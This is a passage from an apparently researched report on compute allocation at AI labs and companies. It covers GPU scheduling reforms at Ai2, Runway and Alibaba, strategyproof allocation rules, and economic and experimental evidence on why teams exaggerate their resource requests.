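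The scheduler also follows what Ai2 calls a time-slicing contract. A job gets a guaranteed minimum running time, after which the scheduler may stop it and give the GPUs to someone else. The guaranteed time counts against the team's budget. A job that no budget covers can still run, but without the guarantee.

Under these rules, both of the old tricks use up the team's allocation. Holding eight GPUs with an idle job for 12 hours now uses 96 GPU-hours. On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, a project with a 35 percent share has 8,400 GPU-hours a day, so the idle job would take a little over 1 percent of its daily allocation. That might not deter someone whose teammates bear most of the loss. But Ai2's managers can also divide time among individual researchers, and a researcher with a personal allocation would feel the loss much more.

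The budgets resemble Google Brain's credits, except that managers set the amounts, so a large project doesn't have to borrow from colleagues.

Park describes a 30-day trial in which teams received 98 percent of the GPU time that their budgets promised. The worst-served of 15 team allocations received 90 percent. Nine out of ten debugging jobs started within 30 seconds, down from two hours. Repairs that needed human intervention fell by 74 percent because jobs now leave faulty machines automatically once their minimum time is over.

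The 98 percent figure is evidence that the scheduler did what managers told it to do, but it doesn't measure whether they funded the right projects. The fall in debugging waits is too large to be chance, although some of it may reflect differences between the work people were doing that month and in the earlier period. This fall is probably the most important result for squatting, since people squatted because debugging was slow, but none of these figures is a direct count of squatters.

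Occupancy, the fraction of available GPU time that some job holds, was 98 percent both before and after the change. High occupancy is the usual sign of a healthy cluster, but it doesn't show whether the GPUs are doing useful work, because an idle job still counts. A manager who watched only this number would have thought the old system was working almost perfectly.

Some researchers are worse off. Interactive sessions are now protected for at most eight hours, which inconveniences people who used to keep one open longer. Large jobs can also wait longer because the free GPUs are scattered in small groups, a problem Ai2 was still investigating in October.

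### Lending reserved chips at Runway

Runway kept fixed reservations and focused on lending out the GPUs that sat idle. Some of its teams train models for weeks, some serve customers in real time and some run short experiments. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes a system in which critical work has reserved quotas and everything else goes into a default queue. That queue has few GPUs of its own but can borrow any that teams with reservations are not using.

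In one example, Team A has 80 GPUs and uses 64, Team B has 40 and uses 24, and Team C has 32 and uses none. That leaves 16 + 16 + 32 = 64 GPUs for the default queue. When Team C returns, the scheduler stops jobs running on borrowed GPUs until there is room, starting with the lowest priority. If several jobs have the same priority, it first stops the one that has been running for the shortest time.

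The owner may still have to wait 20 to 30 minutes, because jobs need time to shut down and one interruption may set off others. This delay hardly matters for a training run that lasts weeks, but it is far too long for a researcher who wants to fix a bug. Runway keeps a separate queue for engineers who need GPUs while they write code, which is the same need that drove Ai2's researchers to squat.

Runway reports that utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points while teams kept their guarantees. On a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, that would be like getting another 200. But Kafonek and Dorsey give no starting level and do not define utilisation. Their examples compare reserved machines with machines in use, so they may mean something close to Ai2's occupancy, which idle jobs can inflate. They also say utilisation is about twice the industry norm, but give no source for the norm.

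The lending very likely works, because any job that runs on an idle reserved GPU is a gain. Its effect on how much quota teams request is less clear. A team at Runway loses nothing when others borrow its GPUs, because it can always take them back. It therefore has no obvious reason to give up a reservation that has become too large, and a good reason to ask for a large one in the first place. Kafonek and Dorsey do not discuss how teams get their reservations or whether they ask for too much.

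When managers reduce a team's reservation, the change can be slow to take effect. The scheduler generally leaves the team's running jobs alone and makes the adjustment only when new jobs need the space, so a team with a job that runs for weeks could keep most of its old share for a long time. Runway had to change people's habits as well as its software, because anyone who submits to the default queue has to save their work often and accept that the job may stop.

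### Prices and idle reserves at Alibaba

Alibaba's records cover far more chips. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses six months of data on 155,410 GPUs and about 14 million jobs from 81 departments. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba and describe systems the company built, so they have some interest in a good result, but they released the data, which lets others check their findings.

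Departments rent capacity and cannot request more than their quota, but they leave a lot of that quota unused. Users told the researchers that they reserve extra GPUs for daily traffic peaks, failures and special events. They may be acting in good faith, since a department suffers if its service goes down during a sale. But when its GPUs sit idle, part of the loss falls on other departments that could have used them.

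Alibaba pays departments to release this reserve. A team can put a service on standby for a few hours in return for a rebate, and cheaper low-priority jobs run on its GPUs until it needs them back. The standby capacity peaks at around 10,000 GPU-hours at midnight, when fewer people are shopping, and low-priority jobs use 90 percent of standby time on average. When a team reclaims its GPUs, removing the low-priority jobs takes 13 seconds on average and a minute at most, much faster than at Runway.

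High-priority jobs alone took up 68 percent of the cluster's GPU capacity, and low-priority jobs raised the total to 93 percent. Li and colleagues present the 25-point difference, which would be almost 39,000 GPUs, as the gain from their lending system, SpotGPU. But both percentages describe the same six months, so the 68 percent does not measure the cluster before SpotGPU. Without the cheap option, some of the departments that ran low-priority jobs would presumably have paid full price for at least part of the work, so the true gain is probably smaller than 25 points.

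*GFS* (2025) evaluates a similar system, which forecasts each customer's demand to decide how much capacity to lend. The system raised the GPU allocation rate by up to 22.8 percent in production clusters. In one cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, the benefit was about $460,000 a month, or less than $46 per GPU. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, or about $1,460 a month, the saving would be around 3 percent, and somewhat more if the GPUs were older and cheaper. That saving is still worthwhile, but the largest percentage in a paper's abstract may be a poor guide to the money saved.

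Alibaba also offers a comparison with Ai2's priority labels, because it charges more for high priority. About a quarter of the GPU capacity in use went to low-priority jobs, whereas at Ai2 the figure fell to zero. The labels also vary with the kind of work:

| Type of job at Alibaba | Share marked high priority |
|---|---|
| Serving users in real time | 99.6% |
| Training | 94.1% |
| Development sessions | 99.6% |
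| Batch work, such as model evaluation and data generation | 1.4% |

One would expect this pattern if people choose high priority only when they need it. Batch work can stop and restart without anyone noticing, so its owners take the discount. Price probably isn't the whole explanation, since Alibaba's departments do very different kinds of work and would differ in urgency anyway. At Ai2, though, jobs had the same priority label even though they surely differed in urgency too.

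Programmers keep development sessions open longer than any other type of task in the data, and use the GPUs less than anyone else does. They choose the higher price for nearly all of these sessions because a sudden stop could lose their work. This looks a lot like squatting, except that their departments pay for it. Charging for GPUs therefore does not stop people from keeping an idle one within reach when they really want it, though development is only 3.4 percent of the workload.

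The median job at Alibaba waits one second, and nine out of ten high-priority tasks start within 101 seconds. These short waits understate the shortage of GPUs, because departments cannot ask for more than their quota and much of the unmet demand never reaches the queue. Ai2's researchers could submit as many jobs as they liked, so their shortage was visible in the logs.

A team can be well within its quota and still have to wait while thousands of GPUs are free, so idle GPUs don't prove that someone is hoarding. A job that takes two GPUs on an eight-GPU server leaves six that can't run a job that needs all eight. Large jobs also run faster when all their GPUs connect to the same network switch. Li and colleagues tested how many 128-GPU jobs the cluster could accept on Nvidia's A100 chips. It had room for eight if a job's GPUs could be on different switches, but none if they had to share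 one.

Even the GPUs assigned to a job may do little work. Among jobs that serve users in real time, the median use of the chips' processing units was 6 percent. This is partly because a large language model can fill a GPU's memory while leaving most of its processing power idle. An executive who wants to know whether a team needs all its GPUs would learn something from that figure, but would need an engineer to explain it.

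The trace leaves out the initial training of very large models, which is the work frontier labs care about most and usually runs on dedicated clusters. Frontier labs probably also keep their flagship runs separate, so that a fair-share rule can't interrupt them. These records are therefore more relevant to the smaller experiments that share the remaining chips, such as those that OpenAI's managers give chips to from their flexible pools.

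### Rules that remove the reason to lie

Computer scientists were studying these problems long before the current shortage. Ai2 repeats a story from a 2011 paper by Ali Ghodsi and colleagues about a search company that gave people dedicated machines only if they could guarantee high utilisation. The company soon found that users were adding infinite loops to their code to make the machines look busy. This is an anecdote about an unnamed company, with no count of how many people did it, but the trick is easy and they had an obvious reason to use it.

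It also suggests why Ai2 was wise to budget GPU time rather than look for idle GPUs. A researcher holding a GPU without needing it could have avoided detection by running a few lines of pointless arithmetic. Under a time budget, that GPU still uses up as much of the budget as an idle one.

Ghodsi and colleagues designed a rule called Dominant Resource Fairness to prevent such tricks from working. It applies when jobs need several resources, such as GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs), in different proportions. The scheduler calculates what fraction of the cluster's total of each resource a team is using. The resource with the largest fraction is the team's dominant resource, and that fraction is its dominant share. The scheduler then repeatedly starts a task from the team with the smallest dominant share, until no more tasks fit.

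Take a cluster with 90 GPUs and 900 CPUs. Each of Team A's tasks needs two GPUs and five CPUs, which is 1/45 of the GPUs and 1/180 of the CPUs, so its dominant resource is GPUs. Each of Team B's tasks needs one GPU and 20 CPUs, which is 1/90 of the GPUs and 1/45 of the CPUs, so its dominant resource is CPUs. One task adds 1/45 to either team's dominant share, and the scheduler therefore gives them equal numbers of tasks. It can fit 30 each:

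| | Tasks | GPUs | CPUs | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 30 | 60 | 150 | 2/3 (GPUs) |
| Team B | 30 | 30 | 600 | 2/3 (CPUs) |

If Team B lies and says that each of its tasks needs two GPUs, its dominant share still grows by 1/45 per task, but one task from each team now takes four GPUs in total instead of three. The GPUs run out when each team has about 22 tasks. Team B has more GPUs than before but can't use the extra ones, because it only has enough CPUs for about 22 tasks, eight fewer than it could run without the lie.

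Understating its needs would not help Team B either. If it claimed 15 CPUs per task, the scheduler would give it 36 GPUs and 540 CPUs. Its tasks actually need 20 CPUs each, so it could run only 27 of them.

A rule is strategyproof if no one can do better by giving false information, whatever the others do. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that Dominant Resource Fairness is strategyproof for claims about what a task needs. The proof assumes that each team's tasks need resources in fixed proportions and that the team wants only to run as many tasks as possible. Under those assumptions, a team that lies can get more of a resource it does not need, but it cannot complete more work.

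Ai2's old priority labels were not strategyproof, because a researcher who labeled a routine job HIGH moved ahead of everyone who had labeled their jobs honestly, and lost nothing by it.

When Alibaba's scheduler has to stop low-priority jobs, it multiplies each job's number of GPUs by the time since its last checkpoint, and tries to stop the jobs that would lose the least work. Li and colleagues found that their scheduler, which includes this rule, cut the completion time of low-priority tasks by 24 percent compared with a simpler version that picked jobs to stop at random. But the rule may have a weakness, because it gives some protection to users who rarely save and so have more work to lose. A user who saved rarely on purpose would risk losing that work if the job were stopped anyway, and the researchers do not report anyone trying this.

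No version of the proof covers false claims about a project's scientific value, because teams do not report that value to the scheduler. Dominant Resource Fairness treats every task a team submits as worth running. It can give some teams larger shares than others, but someone has to choose those shares first, and the proof takes them as given. A team that persuades its manager to double its share will get more chips without reporting anything false to the scheduler.

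The Slurm formula has the same gap. In the earlier example, the team had S = 0.2 and U = 0.4, which gave an F of 0.25. If its manager raises S to 0.4, F rises to 0.5 at once, even though the team's usage has not changed. If the manager had acted on an exaggerated claim, the logs would still look normal, since the jobs would be real and would use the GPUs they requested.

Ai2 says its reform mainly moved the debate about GPU time out of daily operations and into an open budgeting process. A researcher there who wants more chips can no longer get them by labeling a job high-priority or keeping an idle job running, and has to convince a manager that the project deserves a bigger budget. The manager can look up how many GPU-hours the project used last month, but can't tell from the logs whether its next experiment is likely to work.

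## Why teams that know more than the allocator exaggerate

A team that asks for more compute usually knows things the allocator does not, such as how many earlier attempts failed or how fragile its best result is. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Since the 1980s they have modeled its effects inside companies, mostly in cases where headquarters divides money among divisions whose managers all want more.

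Nobody built these models for AI labs, so applying them to labs takes inference at every step. The comparison seems reasonable, because compute is scarce, executives can move it between projects, and it can take months to find out whether a team used it well. One difference is that a company that doubts every proposal can keep its cash, but a lab can't save unused chip-hours, so it will tend to give them to some team anyway.

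### What a central allocator adds

*Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) explains why a company might want headquarters to divide its money. Unlike a bank, headquarters controls the projects, so it can move money from one project to a better one. Stein called this "winner-picking", and it can create value even if the company can't raise any more money.

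Executives don't have to be selfless for this to work. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) summarises the argument that executives may want big empires but, for a given size, would rather have a valuable one.

Stein also found that winner-picking may work better when headquarters oversees a small, focused set of projects. If that carries over to AI, OpenAI's leaders have a better chance of choosing well among a few large projects than among 300.

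All of this depends on the allocator being able to tell good projects from bad ones. An allocator who has to ask the teams which projects are good may gain much less from choosing among them.

### Two teams and one block of compute

Suppose a lab has one block of compute and two teams want it. Each team's project is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4 to the lab, and only that team knows which. The allocator gives the block to the team that claims the higher value and tosses a coin if the claims are equal.

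| Team A's project | Team B's project | Yield if both are honest | Average yield if both claim 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | 8.5 | 7 |

If exaggerating carries no penalty, a team with a weak project should always claim 10. Doing so raises its chance of winning from zero to a half if its rival claims 10, and from a half to one if its rival claims 4. The same reasoning applies to the other team, so both always claim 10, the allocator learns nothing from the claims, and the lab gets 7.

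The teams don't benefit on average either, because each wins half the time, just as it would if both were honest. Ai2's researchers were in a similar position when every job that ran had a HIGH label.

Adding teams makes honesty more valuable to the lab. With three honest teams the average yield is 9.25, and with ten it is nearly 10, because at least one project is almost certainly strong. If everyone claims 10, the yield stays at 7 however many teams there are.

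### Influence activities

Lying is one kind of influence activity, which is any effort that goes into swaying the allocator's decision instead of into the work itself. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining, influence costs, and organization*, used the term "influence costs" for the time and ingenuity people spend on influence activities, the bad decisions that result, and the bad decisions that come from trying to prevent these activities.

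These costs can arise even when executives are honest and wise, as long as an executive has the power to change a decision and depends on other people for information. Those people are often the ones the decision will affect. They may distort or withhold information, neglect their current job to build up their credentials, or waste time working out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them.

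Milgrom and Roberts argued that executives often can't credibly promise to ignore lobbying. In their example, a company wants to motivate its workers by promising to promote the most productive one. When the time comes, the company would rather promote whoever looks best qualified for the new job. Workers can see this coming, so they spend time on their qualifications.

A research director at an AI lab would presumably have the same problem. Suppose the director fixes every team's compute for the quarter and promises not to change it. Halfway through, one team brings a startling result, and moving chips to that team is now the right decision. But if teams expect the director to move chips in such cases, they all have a reason to spend the quarter looking for startling results to present.

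In the two-team example, if each team's pitch takes up time worth 0.5 to the lab, the yield falls from 7 to 6. The lab would do better to skip the pitches and toss a coin.

Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, proposed limiting managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to the staff but little to the organisation. In a lab, dividing a small pool of chips among similar experiments might be such a decision. The choice of the next flagship model clearly matters a lot to the lab, so executives would want to keep their discretion there even if it attracts lobbying.

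### Why good researchers might exaggerate too

In the two-team example, a false claim has no consequences. *Integration, Organizational Processes and Allocation of Resources* (Ozbas, 2003) studies what happens when a false claim damages a manager's reputation.

Managers in this model compete for a budget in two periods. Good managers sometimes have strong projects and sometimes weak ones, while bad managers always have weak ones. Managers know their own type and the quality of their project, but headquarters knows neither. Managers enjoy running a large budget, especially when the project is profitable. After the first period, headquarters sees the results, thinks less of any manager who promised a strong project and delivered a weak one, and favours the others in the second period.

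When there are two managers, only bad ones exaggerate, because they will never have a strong project and so prefer money now. A good manager with a weak project tells the truth and waits, as long as the next period is worth enough.

With three or more managers, good ones may start to exaggerate as well. Take an example in which 80 percent of managers are good and a good manager has a strong project 30 percent of the time. Strong projects return 75 percent more than weak ones, and managers value the next period at 90 percent of the current one. By the model's formulas, a good manager with a weak project faces this choice, if the other good managers are honest:

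| | Budget share gained now by exaggerating | Budget share lost next period | Next period's loss, in terms of budget now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two managers | 50% | 50% | 55% | Honesty |
| Three managers | 52% | 40% | 44% | Exaggeration |

With three managers, each has less to lose by exaggerating, because a good reputation is worth less when both rivals probably have one too. A manager who admits to a weak project also gains very little in the first period, since at least one rival will usually claim to have a strong one. In equilibrium, the good managers exaggerate some of the time.

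The condition is easier to meet when more of the managers are good. That is bad news for a frontier lab, which tries to hire only very good people and has many of them competing for the same chips. If the model applies, exaggeration there would not be a sign that the researchers lacked talent. Ozbas suggested splitting competitors into smaller groups, each with its own budget. This reduces the temptation to exaggerate, but the lab can then no longer move chips from the worst project in one group to the best in another.

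Ozbas also quoted interviews from Bower's 1970 study of how companies choose investments. One interviewee said that any manager worth having "can produce numbers that will make a project look good". Another remark was, "We're making 5% on all those 35% projects." These are anecdotes, but they describe the gap between forecast and result that the theory predicts.

### How a weak team can end up with more

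Exaggeration misleads the allocator. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, by contrast, the chief executive knows which division is stronger but may still give too much to the weaker one.

Two division managers each divide their time between productive work and making themselves attractive to other employers. The second activity is a form of rent-seeking, which means trying to get a bigger reward without producing more. The manager of a weak division gives up less by doing it, because an hour away from a weak business loses less output. That manager also gets less satisfaction from staying, and so is more likely to need something extra to stay.

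The chief executive could offer cash, but in the model cash comes out of a budget that executives can otherwise spend on themselves. Moving investment to the weak division instead reduces the company's output, and the chief executive bears only a small part of that loss.

Suppose the leader of a weak team has an outside offer worth 10 and values the current job at 6. The leader of a strong team has the same offer but values the job at 15. To keep the first leader, the executive has to make the job worth 4 more, and can take some compute from the second without causing a resignation. So the weaker team gets extra compute, even though the executive knows it is weaker.

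In the full result, whether a manager seeks rents depends on how productive the divisions are. A manager in a "low" division always does, and one in a "high" division never does. A manager in a "medium" division does so only if the other manager is likely to do it too and pull investment away.

| Weaker division | Stronger division | Who seeks rents | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or medium | High | Neither | Efficient |
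| Low | High | The weaker division's manager | Too much to the weaker division |
| Low | Low | Both | Efficient; both managers get cash |
| Low | Medium | Both | Possibly too much to the weaker division |
| Medium | Medium | Either both or neither | Efficient if neither does; otherwise possibly too much to the weaker division |

The waste is therefore most likely when one division is much stronger than the other. If both are weak, taking money from one to please the other's manager just makes the first division's manager unhappy too.

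Google offered Anna Goldie more compute to persuade her to stay, which resembles the payment in this model. But nothing suggests that her project was weak, and giving chips to a very good researcher can be a sensible investment. Scharfstein and Stein also acknowledged that their result can reverse if managers of strong divisions get outside offers much more easily than managers of weak ones. That seems likely in AI, where competitors presumably try hardest to hire the people with the best results.

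### Padded requests and refusals

Teams can also mislead the allocator about how much compute a project needs. Antle and Eppen (1985) showed in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* that a company's best response may be to refuse some profitable projects and overfund others. They called the excess funding "organizational slack".

Some invented numbers show how both can happen under one rule. An experiment is worth 100 to a lab and needs 60, 75 or 95 units of compute, with equal chance. Each unit costs the lab 1. Only the team knows how many it needs, and it likes having some left over. If the lab grants every request, the team will always ask for 95, so the lab sets a cap:

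| Most the lab will grant | How often the experiment runs | Lab's gain when it runs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | One time in three | 40 | 13.3 |
| 75 | Two times in three | 25 | 16.7 |
| 95 | Always | 5 | 5 |

The best cap is 75. A team that needs 60 then gets 15 units more than it needs, and a team that needs 95 gets nothing, although its experiment would have been worth the computing power. The lab can look wasteful or stingy, but it can't do better without knowing more. If real labs face this problem, a researcher could be right that a refused project was worth running, even if the rule behind the refusal was a good one.

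Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, similarly found that when managers hold private information, companies can invest too little where capital is very productive and too much where it is not.

Removing all the slack may also be a mistake. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000), in *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design*, pointed out that the hope of some slack can encourage a manager to search harder for a profitable project. A researcher might look harder for ways to run an experiment on fewer chips if the team could keep the chips it saved.

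### Audits and honest failure

An allocator can also check claims. In the two-team example, suppose the allocator audits the winner with probability p and imposes a penalty L if the winner's claim was false. Winning is worth b to the team itself, perhaps because it brings publications or promotions.

If its rival is honest, a team with a weak project that lies wins three times in four. Its expected payoff is (3/4)(b − pL). If it tells the truth, it wins only when the rival's project is also weak and the coin falls its way, which is worth b/4. Honesty is at least as good when

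b/4 ≥ (3/4)(b − pL), or pL ≥ 2b/3.

With b = 1 and L = 4, auditing one winner in six is enough.

This assumes that each team expects the other to be honest. If a team expects its rival to claim 10 whatever happens, it never wins by being honest and gains an expected (1/2)(b − pL) by lying. The lab then has to audit one winner in four to make lying unattractive. So a lab needs more audits to stop exaggeration when everyone already exaggerates than to keep honest teams honest. The share of winners it has to audit also rises with the number of competitors. With ten teams, it is almost one in four even if all the rivals are honest.

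Audits are harder in research because an honest failure can look just like an exaggeration. Suppose a project is worth 20 if it works and nothing if it fails. A strong project works half the time, so it is worth 10 on average, and a weak one works one time in five, so it is worth 4. An auditor who sees only the outcome will punish any team that claimed 10 and failed, even if its claim was honest.

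One weak project in five will now escape the penalty by luck, so the audit rate has to rise to just over one in five. Strong projects fail half the time, and their teams lose an average of 42 percent of what they gain by winning. If the penalty works, no team exaggerates, so every team that is punished was honest.

A strong team may then prefer a safe project worth 8. The team would win half the time instead of three quarters, but would never be penalized. Its expected payoff would be 0.5, compared with 0.44 for the risky project, and the lab would lose the better idea. Milgrom and Roberts described the same problem in ordinary companies, where managers may avoid risky but profitable investments that could hurt their careers.

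Late results weaken the penalty as well. If a quarter of researchers have left the lab before anyone knows whether their claims were true, a penalty of 4 deters them only as much as a penalty of 3 would. The audit rate in the original example would have to rise from one in six to two in nine.

The allocator also has to keep auditing after everyone has become honest. Ozbas noted that in Harris and Raviv's models, headquarters sometimes pays to verify a claim it already knows to be true. A busy research director would be tempted to skip that audit, and teams might notice. In a lab, a serious audit could mean rerunning experiments, which uses the same scarce chips.

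Audits are expensive, so it may be better not to examine small projects at all. Harris and Raviv's *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (1998) found that headquarters should delegate more when proposals cost more to investigate. Malenko's *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (2011) worked out a system in which a manager can spend freely on projects below a certain size from an account that grows over time. The flexible pools that OpenAI's managers now have look a bit like this system, though OpenAI has not said that it chose them to save on reviews.

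Ozbas also saw problems with rewarding managers for honesty instead of punishing them for lies. If managers get a bonus for admitting that a project is weak, a good manager may submit a weak project and take the bonus instead of doing the hard work on a strong one. These contracts may not even be feasible for long projects, such as those in an R&D lab.

### Prices and lotteries

Another way to discourage false claims is to charge for compute, as Google Brain did with its credits. A price separates strong projects from weak ones only if a team gains more from running a strong one. Suppose the compute is worth 1 credit to a team with a strong project and 0.4 to a team with a weak one. At a price of 0.7, only the strong team will buy. But if both teams mainly want the prestige of running a big model, they will pay the same amount, and the lab can't use the price to find out which project is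 stronger.

Credits also need some other good use, because a team whose leftover credits are about to expire will spend them on almost anything. And someone still has to decide how many credits each team gets, so teams may exaggerate then instead.

A lottery gives teams no reason to exaggerate, because their claims don't affect the result. In the two-team example it yields 7, which is no better than when every team lies, but it saves the time teams would spend on pitches. It makes most sense when the projects are similar. If each were worth 10 or 9 instead of 10 or 4, honest competition would yield 9.75 and a lottery 9.5, and the time spent in a few meetings could easily be worth more than the difference. If a lab restricted the lottery to promising projects, teams would again have a reason to exaggerate, since they would have to convince someone that theirs was promising.

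### Fixed shares

A lab can also promise each team part of the compute in advance and let teams compete only for the rest. Ozbas showed that this can make every manager honest in the first period, because managers gain less by exaggerating. In the two-manager version of the earlier example, headquarters would have to allocate about 32 percent of the first-period budget in advance.

However, the company would still be worse off. Moving money between the managers would produce about a fifth less value than it did when the bad ones were lying. Part of the budget would go to weak projects whatever the managers reported. Headquarters would also lose a way to identify bad managers, since they would no longer make claims that turn out to be false. Fixed shares do better in this model when good managers are less common and everyone cares nearly as much about the future as the present.

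Companies seem to lean towards even shares. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a survey of top managers, found this tendency even at firms that actively move money between divisions. That fits the theory, but a wish to avoid arguments would produce the same pattern.

Fixed shares also depend on a promise that executives may not want to keep. OpenAI's executives moved compute from research to image generation in 2025 because customers were waiting, and a fixed research share would probably have come under the same pressure.

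A rigid budget may also drive good people away. Ozbas argued that a manager who turns out to be very good will want to escape it, but can't take the company's assets along. This gives an ordinary company some protection, but it may protect an AI lab less, because a researcher can join a competitor that has plenty of chips.

### Reputation and the case for competition

These models can make competition for compute look worse than it is. In the two-manager example, Ozbas's formulas imply that headquarters still gets about half the benefit it would get from perfect information, even though every bad manager exaggerates. Headquarters would do worse if it always split the money evenly.

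Teams at a lab also compete repeatedly, so a reputation for honesty can be very valuable. Suppose the two teams in the compute example keep competing, and a team caught winning with a false claim gets nothing in any later round. Lying once raises a team's chance of winning that round by 50 percentage points. If the outcome always exposes the lie, a team does better by being honest as long as the chance of another round is at least 57 percent. If only one false claim in five is exposed, that chance has to be at least 87 percent.

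OpenAI's leaders reviewed projects every one to two months in 2025, so its teams should expect many more rounds of review. But an experiment may take longer than that to give a clear answer, so a team could win computing power several times before anyone found out its first claim was false. Large projects also have many contributors, which makes it harder to know whose forecast was wrong. Newcomers have no record, so an allocator who relies on track records may overlook their best ideas.

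Reputation has the least effect on people who don't expect to have a good project later. Ozbas proposed moving managers between jobs so that someone stuck with a poor business has a reason to admit it. A lab might get the same benefit by promising researchers a place on another project if they report that their own is failing.

Researchers may care about the lab's success as well as their own project. In the two-team example, when a team with a weak project lies, the lab loses an average of 3 points if the rival's project is strong and nothing if the rival's project is also weak. A team that would mind the lab losing those 3 points as much as it would enjoy winning the block has no reason to lie. Researchers who own shares or believe in the lab's mission might feel that way about a flagship model, but probably less so about one experiment among hundreds.

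Competition can also bring out information that the allocator would not get otherwise. A rival team often has the expertise to spot a weak baseline or a lucky result, and a good reason to point it out. Teams can also show evidence, which helps if evidence is easier to produce for a strong project. Suppose a convincing small experiment takes resources worth 0.2 to a strong team and 0.6 to a weak team, when winning is worth 1. Showing one raises a team's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, a gain worth 0.5, so the strong team will run it and the weak team won't. The lab then gets the full 8.5, minus the resources used on the experiments. For this to work, teams need some compute before they have convinced anyone, so a small pool open to everybody could make the competition for large blocks more honest.

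## What experiments and company data show about competing for budgets

The simplest models in the last section assume that a team exaggerates whenever it gains by doing so. Researchers in economics and accounting have tested this in laboratory experiments with volunteers, and others have looked for the effects of influence in the accounts of large companies. None studied AI labs. Their results suggest that people lie less than the simplest models predict, and that an allocator's personal ties also affect who gets the money.

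### How much people take when lying pays

A recent experiment is fairly similar to a lab's budget round. *Cheating on a Budget* (Ruffle and Zhang, 2026) put 412 people into groups of four, each sharing a pot of money. Each person rolled a die in private and reported the number as a claim to that many dollars. Someone who rolled a 2 was entitled to $2 but could report a 6, and nobody could check.

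Some groups of four had $24, enough for everyone to claim the maximum. Others had $17, so a false claim could leave somebody else with nothing. In some groups everyone claimed at once, and in others people took turns and could see the earlier claims. If simultaneous claims came to more than $17, a computer picked people at random to get nothing until the remaining claims totaled $17 or less. When people took turns, anyone who asked for more than was left got nothing.

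Four honest people would claim $14 on average. The groups played a single round, then the experimenters reshuffled them for six more.

| How people claimed | Budget | Average group claim, single round | Average group claim, six later rounds | Prediction if people care only about money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | $24 | $17.1 | $18.3 | $24 |
| At the same time | $17 | $16.7 | $17.3 | $23 |
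| In turn | $24 | $18.5 | $19.7 | $24 |
| In turn | $17 | $16.9 | $17.1 | First three people take all $17 |

All the averages are above $14, so some people lied. When everyone claimed at once from the $24 pot, only their conscience limited their claims, yet in the single round they took just 30 percent of the extra money they could have gained by lying. Even in the version with the highest claims, they took less than 60 percent.

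Scarcity did not make people claim more. They claimed slightly less from the $17 pot in both versions, although the difference could be chance when people claimed at the same time. Fear of getting nothing probably held some of them back. Ruffle and Zhang estimate that when people claimed from the $17 pot at the same time, those most willing to take risks claimed about $1.10 more than those least willing. They found no clear link between willingness to take risks and the size of claims where a high claim carried no risk.

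Groups that went over budget claimed less in the next round, and groups that stayed within it claimed more. Ruffle and Zhang think the threat of exclusion made people more careful. Some of the change must come from the dice, though, because groups that go over budget have often rolled high and will tend to roll lower next time. Claims also rose by about 20 cents per person in the final round, when nobody had to face the group again. That fits the idea that reputation restrains people, but the effect is small.

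People took more when they could see what others were taking. With $24 available, those who claimed in turn each took about 36 cents more per round than those who claimed at the same time. With $17, the last person to claim averaged a little over $2, while each of the other three averaged more than $4. In 33 of the 185 rounds in which between $1 and $5 remained, the last person asked for more than was left and so got nothing. Ruffle and Zhang call this a protest, though some of these people may have rolled a high number and refused to report a lower one.

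This may suggest that labs should collect requests and compare them together, as OpenAI's leaders do when they rank projects. Requests for flex compute between budget meetings are more like the queue. However, the game only tests how much people pad a request. In the game, a large claim never beat a smaller one, whereas a team that exaggerates at a lab may win a block of chips that another team would have received.

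### Honesty has limits

Older experiments also find a mixture of honesty and lying. In *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (2001), a well-known experiment by Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser, people playing managers could misreport their costs, but many reported honestly. *Experimental Research in Managerial Accounting*, a 2007 review by Sprinkle and Williamson, cites this as evidence that people respond to moral principles as well as money. But the review also covers experiments in which people misrepresented what they knew for as little as 25 cents, and it concludes that honesty is unlikely to remove the problem completely.

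Much of this research concerns budgetary slack, which here means the gap between what people expect to achieve and the easier target they propose. People usually create more slack when they know much more than their boss does. The pattern may hold only when the difference in knowledge is large, because some experiments with a small difference found no effect or the opposite one. A research director judging hundreds of projects probably knows much less about each one than its team does, so the pattern should apply.

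People also seem to lie more readily for a group. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers reported less honestly when other employees shared the benefit of the slack, and suggested that sharing makes it easier for managers to justify a false report to themselves. This could be a problem for AI labs, where team leaders usually request chips that will also benefit their colleagues.

Partial honesty can still be worth a lot to a lab. In the earlier two-team example, where each project was worth 10 or 4, the lab got 8.5 if both teams were honest and 7 if both always claimed 10. If a team with a weak project lies with probability q, the average yield is

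8.5 − 1.5q.

So if 40 percent of weak teams lie, the lab gets 7.9 and keeps three fifths of the benefit of full honesty.

Lying puts honest teams at a disadvantage. With q = 0.4, a rival claims 10 in 70 percent of cases, and a weak team wins 65 percent of the time if it lies but 15 percent if it tells the truth. If the lab promotes people who have run large projects, it may gradually fill its senior jobs with people who lied. A 45-minute experiment can't show whether this happens.

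### When a promise also becomes a target

Competition for resources can make forecasts more accurate. Fisher, Maines and colleagues (2002), in *Using budgets for performance evaluation*, ran an experiment in which people proposed budgets that their superiors later used to judge their performance. This normally encourages people to propose low targets. When superiors also used the budgets to allocate scarce resources, people stopped doing so, worked harder and performed better.

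The likely reason is that the two uses create opposite incentives. People who want resources have a reason to promise a lot, but people who will later have to meet the promise have a reason to be modest. The result contradicts the idea that competition always makes proposals less honest. But it concerns slack, the tendency to promise too little, and the usual worry at AI labs is that teams promise too much. If a lab allocated chips based on promises and never checked the results, teams would have only the incentive to promise more.

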